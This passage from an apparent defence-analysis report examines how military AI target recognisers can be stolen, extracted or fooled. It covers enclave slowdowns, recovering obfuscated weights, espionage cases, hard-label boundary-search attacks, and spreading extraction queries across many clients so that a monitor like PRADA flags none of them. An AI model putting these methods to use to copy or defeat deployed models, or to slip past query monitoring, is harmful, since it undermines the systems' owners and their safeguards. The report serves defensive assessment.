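Suppose an unprotected recogniser analyses 30 frames a second on a drone that flies at 30 metres a second.

| Protection | Slowdown | Frames per second | Distance flown between results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 30 | 1 m |
| Amulet | 2.8–4.8× | 6–11 | 3–5 m |
| Slalom | 14× | 2 | 14 m |
| Whole model inside the environment | about 22–43× | about 1 | 22–43 m |

A surveillance drone circling over a road could tolerate any of these delays. A drone in its final dive might tolerate Amulet's delay, but with full enclosure it might have time to process only one or two more images of the target. Mao and colleagues designed their system for devices such as phones and laptops, so the slowdown on a weapon's computer could be quite different. An army can recover some speed by using a smaller network or a more powerful chip.

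*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) explains why hiding only the most important weights tends to fail, although it takes far fewer resources than hiding them all. One such scheme, NNSplitter, disguises 0.002% of the weights, which would be about 106 of EfficientNetB0's 5.3 million. An attacker can find the disguised weights by sorting all the weights by size, because a trained network's weights normally form a smooth curve and the disguised ones stand out as clusters. The attacker can then retrain just those weights and obtain a nearly perfect copy. Some schemes that disguise every weight have also failed, because a model trained further from a public one still resembles it closely enough for an attacker to work out the disguise.

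Even a perfect trusted execution environment lets whoever has the device use the model. Mao and colleagues assume an attacker can submit any number of images, and they do not try to prevent the attacker from learning about the model that way. Their system returns only the label, not the scores, so the attacker learns less from each query. An enemy with a working drone computer could still test disguises on it until one succeeded. To prevent that, the computer must be unable to run after the drone crashes, for example because it no longer has its key.

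### US anti-tamper policy

The Pentagon calls such measures anti-tamper protection and has had a policy on them since 1999. Its current directive, 5200.47E, dates from 2015 and defines anti-tamper as engineering meant to prevent or delay the exploitation of critical technology in American weapons, including exported ones. One stated purpose is to make it harder for an enemy to develop countermeasures. Because the definition includes delay, it suits a recogniser that its owner plans to replace anyway.

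The policy has been hard to apply. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2004 that managers could reach different conclusions about which technologies were critical. Protection also raised costs and delayed some programmes, particularly when managers added it late. The report predates AI-guided weapons, but a model's weights raise the same difficulty. Somebody has to decide that the weights are critical before the programme chooses a computer, or the computer may be unable to protect them.

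The cost of protecting each unit matters more for a cheap drone than for a fighter aircraft. An army that expects to lose thousands of drones may reasonably spend little on protecting each one, provided it does not use the same recogniser in a more valuable weapon.

### Turning a model into an attack

An enemy who has all of a model's weights can still fail at the last stage, when the attack has to work in the field. The enemy must produce a pattern that survives printing, weather and changes of angle, then get it onto the right vehicles or buildings before the model changes. RAND's team had full knowledge of its detectors, but its printed patches still failed to hide a Jeep from a drone.

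The Molniya's other files might help Ukraine more quickly than its weights. If the code lists propane tanks as targets, petrol station owners can screen or move the tanks without computing an adversarial attack. If the terrain images cover a narrow strip of ground, they might reveal the drone's direction of approach, which helped an attacker more than any other knowledge in the radar simulations. DroneXL reports that Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told the New York Times that the drone was trained in simulation. If he is right, Ukraine could generate similar images and train its own surrogate model on them.

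Ukraine's work on other parts of Russian drones suggests how long it may take to study and counter a recovered system. *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports on a visit to a defence ministry laboratory that dismantles recovered weapons. In October, its researchers were studying a magnetic sensor that might keep a drone on course when Ukraine jams its satellite navigation. They had found it a week or two earlier and did not yet know its exact purpose. They estimated that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months, while Russia can make further changes after two or three.

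At that pace, work that began with the Molniyas recovered in early July 2026 would produce a countermeasure between early November and early January, so the lack of public signs of one by early December is weak evidence that the captured software was useless. A computed pattern might take less time than a new jammer because the designers can run it against the captured model thousands of times a day, but they would still have to test it outdoors.

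## Espionage and insider theft

An enemy who recovers a crashed drone learns about the model it carried. A thief inside the programme can copy the model before it enters service and also take files that no drone carries, such as training images and test reports.

### What each stolen item is worth

| Stolen item | What an attacker can do with it | What ends its value |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the code to run them | Compute patterns directly and try any disguise in private | A new model that makes different mistakes |
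| Training data | Train a surrogate, and see which vehicles, seasons and angles are missing | New images that fill the gaps |
| Architecture | Choose a closer surrogate | A different architecture |
| Test reports | Recreate the conditions in which the model failed | Fixes for the listed failures |

Model weights are the most useful thing for an attacker to steal, because they allow unlimited tests in private. RAND calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work, which a thief could also put to their own use. This is less of a reason to steal a military target-recognition model. Russia would gain little by fitting its own drones with a model that finds Russian trucks, so it would steal one mainly to defeat it.

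Knowing the training data alone added little in RAND's experiment on small photographs, but another army's radar or infrared images are much harder to imitate. Stolen training images also show what the developers left out. If none shows a vehicle in snow, the enemy can guess that the model does badly in winter. Training data may stay useful for longer than weights, because developers often add to a collection rather than replace it when they retrain a model. The architecture is the least useful on its own, since an enemy can often guess it.

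Test reports take the least technical skill to exploit. The Marines who beat DARPA's detector had to guess that somersaults would work, but they would have learned this from a report of known failures. Suppose a report gives a detection rate of 95% on open roads by day and 40% under trees at dusk. A commander with 20 trucks should expect one to escape detection if they use open roads by day, and 12 if they wait for dusk and keep to the woods. A report may also state the score at which the weapon treats an object as a target, so someone designing a pattern to fool the weapon can learn how far the score has to fall.

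### Adolf Tolkachev

Adolf Tolkachev was a systems designer at a Moscow research institute that worked on military radar. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), a history based on CIA files, describes how he first approached the agency's Moscow chief at a petrol station in January 1977. The CIA suspected a KGB trap and took more than a year to respond. From 1978 until early 1985, Tolkachev gave the agency hundreds of rolls of film and hundreds of pages of notes. He took many of the documents home in his lunch hour and photographed them with a camera clamped to the back of a chair.

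His material covered new aircraft radars, weapons-aiming systems, and airborne and surface-to-air missiles. It included test results on radar performance and on fighter radars' resistance to jamming, which the CIA had sought for years and could not get by technical means. These results are much like a recogniser's test reports. They could show an opponent which kinds of interference the designers had tried and how the radar performed against them. In March 1983 he also passed on information about a fighter's target-recognition system.

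American officials valued Tolkachev's information highly. At a seminar in May 1979, military representatives said it had saved them "up to five years of R&D time". That December, the Defense Department reported that the Air Force had completely reversed its plans for a multimillion-dollar electronics package on one of its latest fighters. Dujmovic's 2016 review of *The Billion Dollar Spy*, the journalist David Hoffman's book on the case, cites an Air Force estimate of roughly $2 billion saved in research and development, but dates the estimate to mid-1980 in one place and 1982 in another. Hoffman notes that US Air Force fighters shot down 39 Iraqi aircraft in 1991 without a loss in air combat, but he treats Tolkachev's information as only one of many causes.

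The savings estimates came from the recipients of Tolkachev's intelligence, and neither Royden nor Dujmovic explains how they were calculated. The Air Force's change of plan is better evidence because it is a specific decision. Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA historian, argues that Tolkachev was part of a KGB deception. According to Dujmovic, one of Fischer's few factual points was that the institute was too far from Tolkachev's home for lunchtime photography, but Hoffman shows that the journey was easy. A military recipient also found that the early material agreed fully with what the United States already knew from photographs and intercepted communications.

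The institute's security rules slowed Tolkachev but did not stop him. In December 1979 the institute began requiring staff to leave their building passes at the library when they borrowed secret documents. Women on the staff complained that they could no longer go shopping at lunchtime, and the institute dropped the rule within about two months. The library's sign-out card listed everything Tolkachev had borrowed, much of it unrelated to his own work, so the CIA forged a clean card and he swapped it for the real one.

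In April 1983 security officers investigated a possible leak about the target-recognition system and asked for a list of everyone who knew about it. Tolkachev burned what he could of his spying equipment, and the officers did not identify him. Royden has little doubt that Edward Lee Howard, a dismissed CIA officer, betrayed Tolkachev to the KGB in 1984 or 1985. The Soviet Union arrested Tolkachev in 1985, about two years after it had apparently suspected a leak, and executed him the next year.

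### Thefts from contractors

Chenguang Gong began copying files from a research company near Los Angeles less than three months after he started working there. According to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* (2025), he moved more than 3,600 files to personal storage devices in about four weeks, half of them after he had accepted a job with a competitor. The files included blueprints for space-based infrared sensors that detect missile launches and for infrared sensors that warn aircraft of heat-seeking missiles. He pleaded guilty in July 2025 to one count of trade-secret theft, and in November a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

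Prosecutors described a long pattern of theft to benefit China's military, and Gong had applied repeatedly to Chinese government talent programmes. But he did not plead guilty to espionage, and the department does not say that the files reached China. Investigators found some of the files on devices at his temporary home.

Gong's files described sensors, not a recognition model, but sensor designs can help an enemy deceive such a model. The files included the design of a readout circuit, which turns an infrared detector's signal into data that software can use. An enemy who knew the circuit's sensitivity and noise could simulate more accurately what the software receives. The enemy would then be less likely to design a pattern that, like RAND's patches, works in an image file but fails outdoors.

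Thieves have taken data on the F-35 fighter through the companies that supply it. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in California to conspiring with two hackers in China to steal military data from American contractors, including Boeing, and was sentenced to 46 months in prison. He had told the hackers which people and files to target, and their targets included data on the F-35, the F-22 and the C-17 transport aircraft. In 2017 an Australian official disclosed that an intruder had copied about 30 gigabytes of data, including some on the F-35, from an Australian subcontractor with about 50 employees, only one of whom looked after its computers. The Australian government described the data as commercially sensitive but unclassified.

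The resemblance between the F-35 and newer Chinese fighters is weak evidence that China used stolen designs, although commentators often cite it as proof. Engineers can copy an aircraft's shape from photographs, and the shape reveals little about its radar or software. The thefts are better evidence that an intruder can bypass a well-defended main contractor. A company that labels training images for a recogniser could be a similar weak point. In November 2025 the Pentagon began to make cybersecurity certification a condition of new contracts.

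In another case, the stolen secrets did reach a foreign buyer. Peter Williams, a former executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of trade-secret theft, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026). In February 2026 the State Department penalised Operation Zero, a Russian broker, over secrets stolen from an American company, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The Treasury acted at the same time against buyers and distributors of hacking tools. A buyer can use such tools immediately, whereas a sensor blueprint is useful only after months of engineering.

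### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The material included designs for Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). During the same period Ding was in talks to join one Chinese technology company and was setting up another.

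A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The trade-secret convictions stood, but Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

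On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The following month the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing against his conviction.

Ding copied documents into a note-taking app and saved them as PDF files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). His lawyers argued that the files were not trade secrets because more than 160,000 employees could open many of them and some carried no confidentiality notice. The jury disagreed, but the figure also shows how many potential thieves a large company may have. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's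 *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Google detected the theft, but Ding was still an employee in December 2023, eight months after the last of those uploads.

The charges covered chips and computing systems, not model weights. A company may guard its weights much more closely than its design documents, so the case is better evidence of how well AI developers protect documents such as test reports than of how well they protect weights.

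### Undetected, unused and outdated files

Court records over-represent thieves who make mistakes. Gong and Ding were both changing jobs, which gives an employer a reason to check what someone has copied. Tolkachev stayed at his institute for all seven years of his spying, and John Walker and his associates sold American cipher keys for 17 years. Both men were discovered because somebody informed on them. A prosecutor also needs a suspect who can be arrested and evidence the government is willing to discuss in public, so an intruder who copies a recogniser from a network and stays abroad may never appear in court.

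Stolen files may also go unused. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, while the prosecution argued that they would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. The theft convictions do not settle that dispute. In general, only the recipient knows whether stolen files helped, even though the victim knows what was taken. The history of Tolkachev's case is unusually informative about how the stolen material was used because the recipient wrote it.

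His information also stayed useful for far longer than a stolen recogniser might. According to an internal CIA memorandum of July 1980, it would keep its value for at least eight to ten years even if the Soviets discovered him, because they would need that long to design, test and deploy replacements. American analysts were still working through it in about 1990.

An army can retrain a recogniser much faster than it can replace a radar. If it replaces the model every R months, a stolen copy takes D months to reach the enemy's engineers, and a countermeasure takes C months, the enemy can use the countermeasure against that model for at most

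R − D − C months

This assumes that the thief copies the model on its first day in service. Suppose D is two months, and C is the four to six months that a Ukrainian laboratory quoted for countermeasures to Russian drones. If the model is replaced yearly, the enemy can use the countermeasure for four to six months. If it is replaced every six months, the countermeasure arrives as the model goes out of service, or up to two months later. The stolen copy may still serve as a surrogate for the new model, and a thief who stays in the programme can steal the new model too.

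### Grading thieves and defences

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND grade attackers on a five-step scale of operational capacity and define five matching levels of security. A developer at a given level should probably be able to stop attackers up to the same step. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 2 professional criminals who look for easy targets, and level 3 crime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 is meant to stop the standard operations of leading state cyber services, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable ones. Irregular, a co-author's security company, counts 38 distinct methods of attack in its summary of the study, which estimates how feasible each would be for each class of attacker.

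Gong and Ding, who apparently acted alone, were level 3 threats. Tolkachev is harder to classify because he was an insider whom a state supplied with miniature cameras, a copy of his building pass and a forged library card. A programme that screens staff only for carelessness or greed is not prepared for an insider with that kind of help.

Lisa Thiergart, in a talk titled *Security*, estimated that most leading AI laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Her estimate was informal because, as she noted, nobody states these levels publicly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since begun to turn level 5 into requirements for AI data centres. Another RAND report, on how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce their security rules, found that a working system needs capable institutions, clear requirements, ways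 to verify compliance, and enforcement. The White House has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

Some defences that help protect a large language model would do little for a recogniser. For example, a company can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold a model's weights. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need 23 days to copy a model with a trillion weights, which fills 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. EfficientNetB0, the small image network described earlier, fills 10.6 megabytes and would take about 11 seconds. A data centre's defences also stop protecting the weights once the army loads them onto drones.

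Test reports can stay inside the programme, but people must read them to do their jobs, and a reader can memorise a list of failures or photograph it, as Tolkachev did. The programme can reduce this risk by giving each report to fewer people, but then fewer people can spot flaws or check that somebody has fixed them.

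## Learning a system's behaviour by probing it

An enemy with no wreckage to examine and no spy in the programme can still probe a system and watch how it responds. Researchers do this to image classifiers that return only a label, and have become very efficient at it. Armed forces have done it to each other's radars since the 1940s, but they get far fewer attempts and see the results much less clearly.

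### Finding a boundary from labels alone

A classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is the border between two regions. An attacker learns almost nothing from a small change to an image far from the boundary, because the label stays the same. Near the boundary, the same change may flip the label, depending on the weights, so the attacker can learn something about the weights from whether it does.

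The toy recogniser described earlier has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. Suppose an attacker has one image that the recogniser labels "truck" and another that it labels "tree", and their truck scores differ by 20. The attacker submits an even blend of the two. If the answer is "truck", the boundary lies between the blend and the tree, and if not, it lies between the blend and the truck. Each further query halves the remaining stretch, so after 11 queries the attacker has an image that is still labelled "truck" but scores less than 0.01 above the boundary.

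The attacker then brightens one pixel by one step. If that pixel's weight is negative, the truck score falls by 0.01 and the label changes; otherwise the label stays the same. The attacker restores the pixel and moves on to the next. After 10,000 queries the attacker knows the sign of every weight, which is all the strongest attack on this recogniser requires.

In a real network the boundary curves, so what the attacker learns at one point holds only nearby. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) therefore works in rounds. The attacker starts from an image the model already misclassifies and searches the line between it and the original photograph for the boundary. The attacker then nudges the boundary image in many random directions, notes which nudges leave it misclassified, and averages the results to estimate the direction straight across the boundary. A step in that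 direction gives the starting point for the next round, which should end closer to the original. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the method to classifiers whose answers vary at random, where a single wrong label can make the search continue in the wrong half of the line.

### Current query counts

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that needs far fewer queries. It marks every pixel as "brighter" or "darker" and finds the smallest uniform change in those directions that flips the label. It then reverses the marks on a block of pixels, keeps the reversal if a smaller change now flips the label, and moves on to smaller blocks. The first set of marks follows the photograph's own pattern of coarse and fine detail and requires no queries. The attack can succeed even if many marks are wrong. Liu and colleagues cite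 earlier work in which getting the direction right for the most influential 20–30% of pixels was enough to fool a model more than 70% of the time.

The tests used 200 photographs per model and allowed an attack to change each pixel by up to 5% of the brightness range. ADBA is the best earlier attack of this type. CLIP is a family of large models trained on pictures and captions.

| Query limit | HopSkipJump, ResNet-50 | ADBA, ResNet-50 | Liu and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Liu and colleagues, CLIP model |
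|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 22.5% | 55% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 15% | 49.5% | 66% | 50% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 87.5% | 92% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% | 78.5% |
| 3,000 | 23% | 99% | 100% | 88.5% |

With the 3,000-query limit, the new attack on ResNet-50 took an average of 180 queries per photograph, but half the photographs took no more than 39. Against four commercial image-labelling services, including Google's and Baidu's, it typically took 10 to 20 queries.

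Each search fools the model on one image file, and the attacker can resubmit that file with exact changes to any pixel. A drone captures a new image of a vehicle on each pass, and a pattern that works in one image may fail in the next. An army therefore should not treat 39 as the number of decoys an enemy has to fly.

The number of queries needed also depends on the attacker's goal. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, measured how much an attacker must alter a photograph after a given number of queries. After 10,000 queries, the average alteration was 9.3 on their scale if any wrong label would do, and 24.0 if the attacker needed a particular one. A truck crew usually has the easier task, because it only needs the drone to mislabel the truck.

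### Copying a model from its answers

An attacker who wants a reusable result can train a copy of the system, called a surrogate model. The attacker submits a set of images, records the system's answers and trains the surrogate on them. The surrogate then helps the attacker choose the next queries, such as images it classifies with low confidence, because those lie near the boundary between classes, where an answer is most informative. After several rounds, the attacker stops querying the system and uses the surrogate to design attacks in private.

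In *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) at the defence company Thales and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology studied this threat for military networks, where many units might share one AI service. They tested PRADA, a published defence that looks for unnatural patterns in each client's queries. When one client sent all 2,500 of the attacker's queries, PRADA flagged 46% of them and raised no false alarms. When 400 cooperating clients took turns sending them, it flagged none, because each client sent only six or seven queries and PRADA does not begin its statistical test until a client has sent 50.

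Pooling all the clients' queries raised the detection rate to 83%. The attackers responded by hiding their queries among ordinary ones, which made up 99% of the traffic. The pooled version still flagged nearly all the attack queries, but 99 of every 100 alarms were false, about the same as if it had flagged everything. Hiding 2,500 useful queries this way requires sending about 250,000 messages, which is feasible on a computer network but not with drones.

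The study's target was a small network that reads handwritten digits, and Schwarzer and colleagues report how well the defence detected the queries, not how accurate the stolen copies were. The study is therefore good evidence that a defender who watches each client separately will miss a coordinated campaign, but little evidence of how many queries it would take to copy a target recogniser. Likewise, in air defence, if an enemy spreads its decoys across a long front, each battery sees only a few, and only someone who collects the reports from all the batteries can see the pattern.

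### Ferret flights and ghost aircraft

By 1947, the United States was flying "ferret" aircraft along Soviet borders to record radar signals, which would help bombers avoid or jam the radars in a war. Crews could not record a radar that was switched off, so they often provoked a response. The Space Review's *Robotic ravens* describes aircraft that headed straight for the border and turned away at the last minute. Analysts could work out a radar's location, frequency and pulse pattern from the signal it sent in response.

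Each attempt put a crew at risk. Peterson's NSA history, *Maybe You Had to Be There*, lists 13 American reconnaissance aircraft that Soviet forces shot down between 1950 and 1964. Carroll's *The Silent War* (1964) puts the total number of American aircraft lost along the communist frontiers since 1950 at 26, with 108 airmen dead or captured. After Soviet fighters shot down a C-130 in September 1958, the Air Force's intelligence director stopped one group of flights and ordered a review. The review found that the aircraft collected far more than ground stations did, and the flights resumed.

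The CIA needed to know how small an aircraft Soviet radars could detect because it was building the Oxcart, a spy plane meant to be nearly invisible to radar. Recording the radars' signals did not show this. *Engineering in the CIA*, a memoir by Poteat, the engineer in charge, describes the solution, Project PALLADIUM. His team received a Soviet radar's pulse, delayed it and sent it back, which made a false aircraft appear on the operator's screen. The team could move the aircraft by varying the delay, and could make it look as large or as small as they liked. NSA linguists listened to Soviet communications to find out whether the operators had reported it.

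During the Cuban missile crisis, the team flew a ghost fighter towards Havana from a destroyer offshore. A submarine was to surface and release balloons carrying metal spheres of different sizes into the ghost's path. The smallest sphere that the Soviet operators reported would mark the limit of their missile radar's sensitivity. This is a search for a decision boundary along one dimension, size, with "reported" and "not reported" as the two labels.

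Poteat's team concluded that the radars would detect the Oxcart as soon as it came over the horizon. The team also worked out how small a radar target a later aircraft would have to be, and he writes that the F-117 and B-2 eventually met that goal. He is describing his own project, so he may overrate it, but the finding about the Oxcart is more credible than a favourable one would be, because his employer wanted to fly the aircraft.

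A single flight could answer some questions. Poteat (2014), in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, recalls that analysts did not know whether a new Soviet radar could measure altitude. An American RB-47 over the Sea of Japan abruptly dropped 5,000 feet and climbed again, and an NSA listening post heard the Soviets report the change.

### Drones and decoys over the Bekaa Valley and Ukraine

In June 1982 Israel attacked Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. According to Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site, Israeli drones had flown into the valley for months beforehand to make the Syrians turn on their radars, which revealed where the batteries were and what signals they used. The site misdates the battle, so its details need support from other sources. Time's *Lebanon Invasion*, written during the war, provides some, reporting that Israel could tune its Shrike missiles,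 which home in on radar transmissions, to a frequency "probably recorded" by drones before the strikes. Missilery.info's *Attack of "Cube" SAM by UAV* adds that some drones imitated strike aircraft on Syrian screens while others recorded and relayed the radars' emissions.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* reports that Israel destroyed 19 batteries with no losses of its own. Clary (1988), in *The Bekaa Valley*, a US Air Force case study, calls it "one of the most spectacular and lopsided operations from modern warfare". Probing was only one cause, since Israel also had aerial photographs, better aircraft and years of practice over Lebanon. The Syrians also adapted afterwards. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Probable Syrian Counter-Antiradiation Missile Tactics Syria-Lebanon Border SAM Site S25* (1982), an American intelligence report dated 23 July, identified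 two guidance radars 95 metres apart at a single missile site and judged this a probable tactic against anti-radiation missiles.

Russia sends unarmed decoy drones into Ukraine among its Shahed attack drones. Their most obvious purpose is to draw fire and use up ammunition, which alone would make them worth sending, but each one can also serve as a query if somebody records what happened to it. A decoy that stops transmitting has probably been shot down or jammed, and receivers across the border might pick up the radars that tracked it. Over a few weeks, such records could reveal weakly defended routes and show whether Ukrainian crews can tell decoys from armed drones. There is little public evidence of what Russia has learned this way.

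All these probes tested people as well as machines. A battery that ignores a decoy may simply be short of missiles.

### How long a campaign would take

Suppose an enemy flies 50 decoys a night against an air-defence system and needs 10,000 queries, as the attacker of the toy recogniser did. The campaign takes 200 nights if every response is clear. Now suppose the enemy misreads one response in five. Such mistakes are easy to make even at close range: over Cuba, a fighter pilot radioed that he had Poteat's ghost aircraft in sight. The enemy can repeat each query five times and accept the majority answer, which is correct with probability

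0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94

The campaign now needs 50,000 decoys and lasts 1,000 nights, or nearly three years. The calculation also assumes errors are independent. If fog hides the responses all night, five repeats that night are little better than one.

A careful enemy would not repeat every query equally. In the toy example, the first 11 queries matter most, because one wrong answer there puts the attacker far from the boundary. With one answer in five wrong, the chance of getting all 11 right is only 9%. If the enemy repeats each of them 15 times, the chance rises to about 95% for just 165 decoys. The other queries each concern one pixel, and an error spoils only that pixel. A single pass would get 80% of the signs right and produce an attack with 60% of full strength, compared with 88% after five repeats. An enemy who can accept the weaker attack therefore finishes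 in about 203 nights. (No decoy can alter one pixel at a time, so a real campaign would learn less from each flight.)

An attacker can shorten the search by using a surrogate model to choose which directions to try first. With two surrogates, Xu and colleagues' attack needed an average alteration of 9.9 after 2,000 queries, close to the 9.3 it needed after 10,000 queries without them. Against a CLIP model, the attack succeeded 49% of the time after 2,000 queries with surrogates and 31% of the time after 10,000 queries without them. As with transfer, the benefit depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

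| Aim | Decoys | Nights at 50 a night |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the boundary, five repeats per query | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Estimate the boundary, clear responses | 10,000 | 200 |
| The same with good surrogates, at the rate Xu and colleagues found | 2,000 | 40 |
| Find which of eight decoy designs draws most fire, 25 flights each | 200 | 4 |

An enemy who only wants to know which decoy design works best needs even less time. If one design draws fire on 80% of its flights and the next best on 40%, then 25 flights of each will nearly always identify the better one, without revealing anything about the model's weights. Probing can therefore be harmful even if nobody could map the model's boundary in wartime.

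### What it costs to give less away

A defender can keep its radars off, which soldiers call emission control. Carroll reported that Soviet forces typically held back their transmissions until the last minute, so an aircraft might have to cross the border to record their tracking and missile-guidance radars. American forces kept everything on, and a flight 100 miles offshore could collect a great deal. Soviet operators could also turn off their radars when a ferret satellite passed overhead, since its orbit was predictable. The Space Review calls this inconvenient for them, but it would be more dangerous in a war, because a radar that is off cannot warn of an attack, and an enemy who knows when the radars are off can time its arrival to match.

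Holding fire is more dangerous. Suppose ten armed drones arrive with the 50 decoys and the crew can't tell them apart. To make one response in five misleading, the crew could hold fire at random on a fifth of everything it sees. It would then let through two armed drones a night on average, or 400 over a campaign of 200 nights. The harm would far outweigh the benefit, because the enemy in the toy example would still get an attack with 60% of full strength.

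If a crew can recognise decoys and ignores them all, the enemy learns that the decoys don't work and builds better ones. The crew can hide this ability by shooting at a few decoys at random, though this uses some ammunition. It can also delay its response until the decoy is out of the enemy's view, but a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 3 kilometres in each minute of delay, which leaves less time for a second shot.

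Deception is easier on computer networks. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) proposes a defence for intrusion-detection software. When the defence suspects a probe, it slightly distorts the traffic features that the attacker is probably using. Ennaji et al. report that this misleads the attacker without weakening detection. The software can corrupt the feedback and still make the right decision, which a missile battery usually cannot do because the launch is both the decision and the feedback.

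PALLADIUM suggests that encrypting operators' reports would sacrifice much less than holding fire. The CIA learned nothing from the ghost aircraft until NSA overheard the operators' reports, so encrypting them would have defeated that version of the test. Encryption would not hide a launch or a radar beam.

The defender can also change the system during the campaign, which makes the answers to earlier probes less reliable. In Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 conference report, Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University called for such "algorithmic agility", which means constantly adjusting a model's weights. But every adjustment needs testing, and the earlier answers may still be partly right. Some forces also keep certain modes switched off until war so that peacetime probes cannot reveal them.

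### Systems an opponent can buy or visit

These limits on feedback protect a weapon much better than a surveillance product on open sale. An opponent who buys the same camera and software can test disguises on a workbench, with clear results and no losses. If the software runs without an internet connection, the maker cannot see the queries or check them for suspicious patterns. If it runs as an online service, the maker can count queries, but 10 to 20 from one customer would hardly stand out. Liu and colleagues also got past Blacklight, a defence that looks for related queries, without being detected. They tested only image files, so an opponent with a printed disguise would need more attempts, but could make them.

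An opponent can also test some systems where they are installed by watching how they respond. An automatic passport gate opens or stays shut, and a toll camera's owner sends a bill or does not. Ten people who each try a gate twice a day can make 1,000 queries in 50 days. The opponent does not have to lose an aircraft to run these tests, though guards may question people whom the gate keeps rejecting.

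A camera that silently alerts a control room doesn't show a passer-by whether it has detected them, but an opponent who can buy the same model elsewhere can probe that copy instead. If an army uses the same recogniser in a drone and an exported security camera, the drone therefore loses the protection it would have had from scarce battlefield feedback.

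## Commercial and open-source components as a source of knowledge

An opponent who cannot buy a copy of a recogniser can often obtain many of its parts. Developers usually start with a network someone else has trained on ordinary photographs, train it further on pictures of their own targets (fine-tuning), and run the result on a commercial computer. An enemy can follow the same steps with the same parts.

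### Which parts an enemy can obtain

Smith and Ingram divide an AI system into models, data, software, run-time environment and hardware. The table below divides the models and data further and adds the rules that turn a score into a decision.

| Layer | Where an enemy can get it | What the enemy still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Electronics distributors | Which model, until a wreck turns up |
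| Run-time software | Free downloads | Version and settings |
| Pretrained network | Public model libraries | Which network the developer chose |
| Public training data | Free downloads | Which collections the developer used |
| Fine-tuning data | Theft, or an imitation | Most of the contents |
| Thresholds and decision rules | Theft or a readable wreck | Nearly everything |

Investigators have found Jetson computers in several Russian weapons. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) identifies 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones. American companies made 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, mostly ordinary commercial parts that Ukraine or its allies can buy.

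The fielded network may differ slightly from the public file even if the developer has not retrained it. Smith and Ingram note that developers often shrink a network for a small computer by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. This usually reduces accuracy only slightly, so the two versions should behave similarly.

*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) notes that most object detectors are first trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Woo and Lee made their aerial car detector by fine-tuning a COCO-trained YOLOv3 on a second public collection, Cars Overhead With Context. Anyone can repeat this process to get a close surrogate.

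Public data also covers some military targets. The US Air Force and DARPA collected the MSTAR radar images in the 1990s, mostly of Soviet-designed vehicles such as the T-72 tank, which both sides still use in Ukraine. In 2018, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and a Pentagon innovation unit released xView, a collection of satellite images with about a million labelled objects, including trucks, ships and aircraft. An attacker can train a surrogate on either dataset without spying. But MSTAR shows only a few vehicles through one type of radar, so a surrogate trained on it may be a poor guide to a recogniser that uses a different type.

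### Why fine-tuning leaves much of a network known

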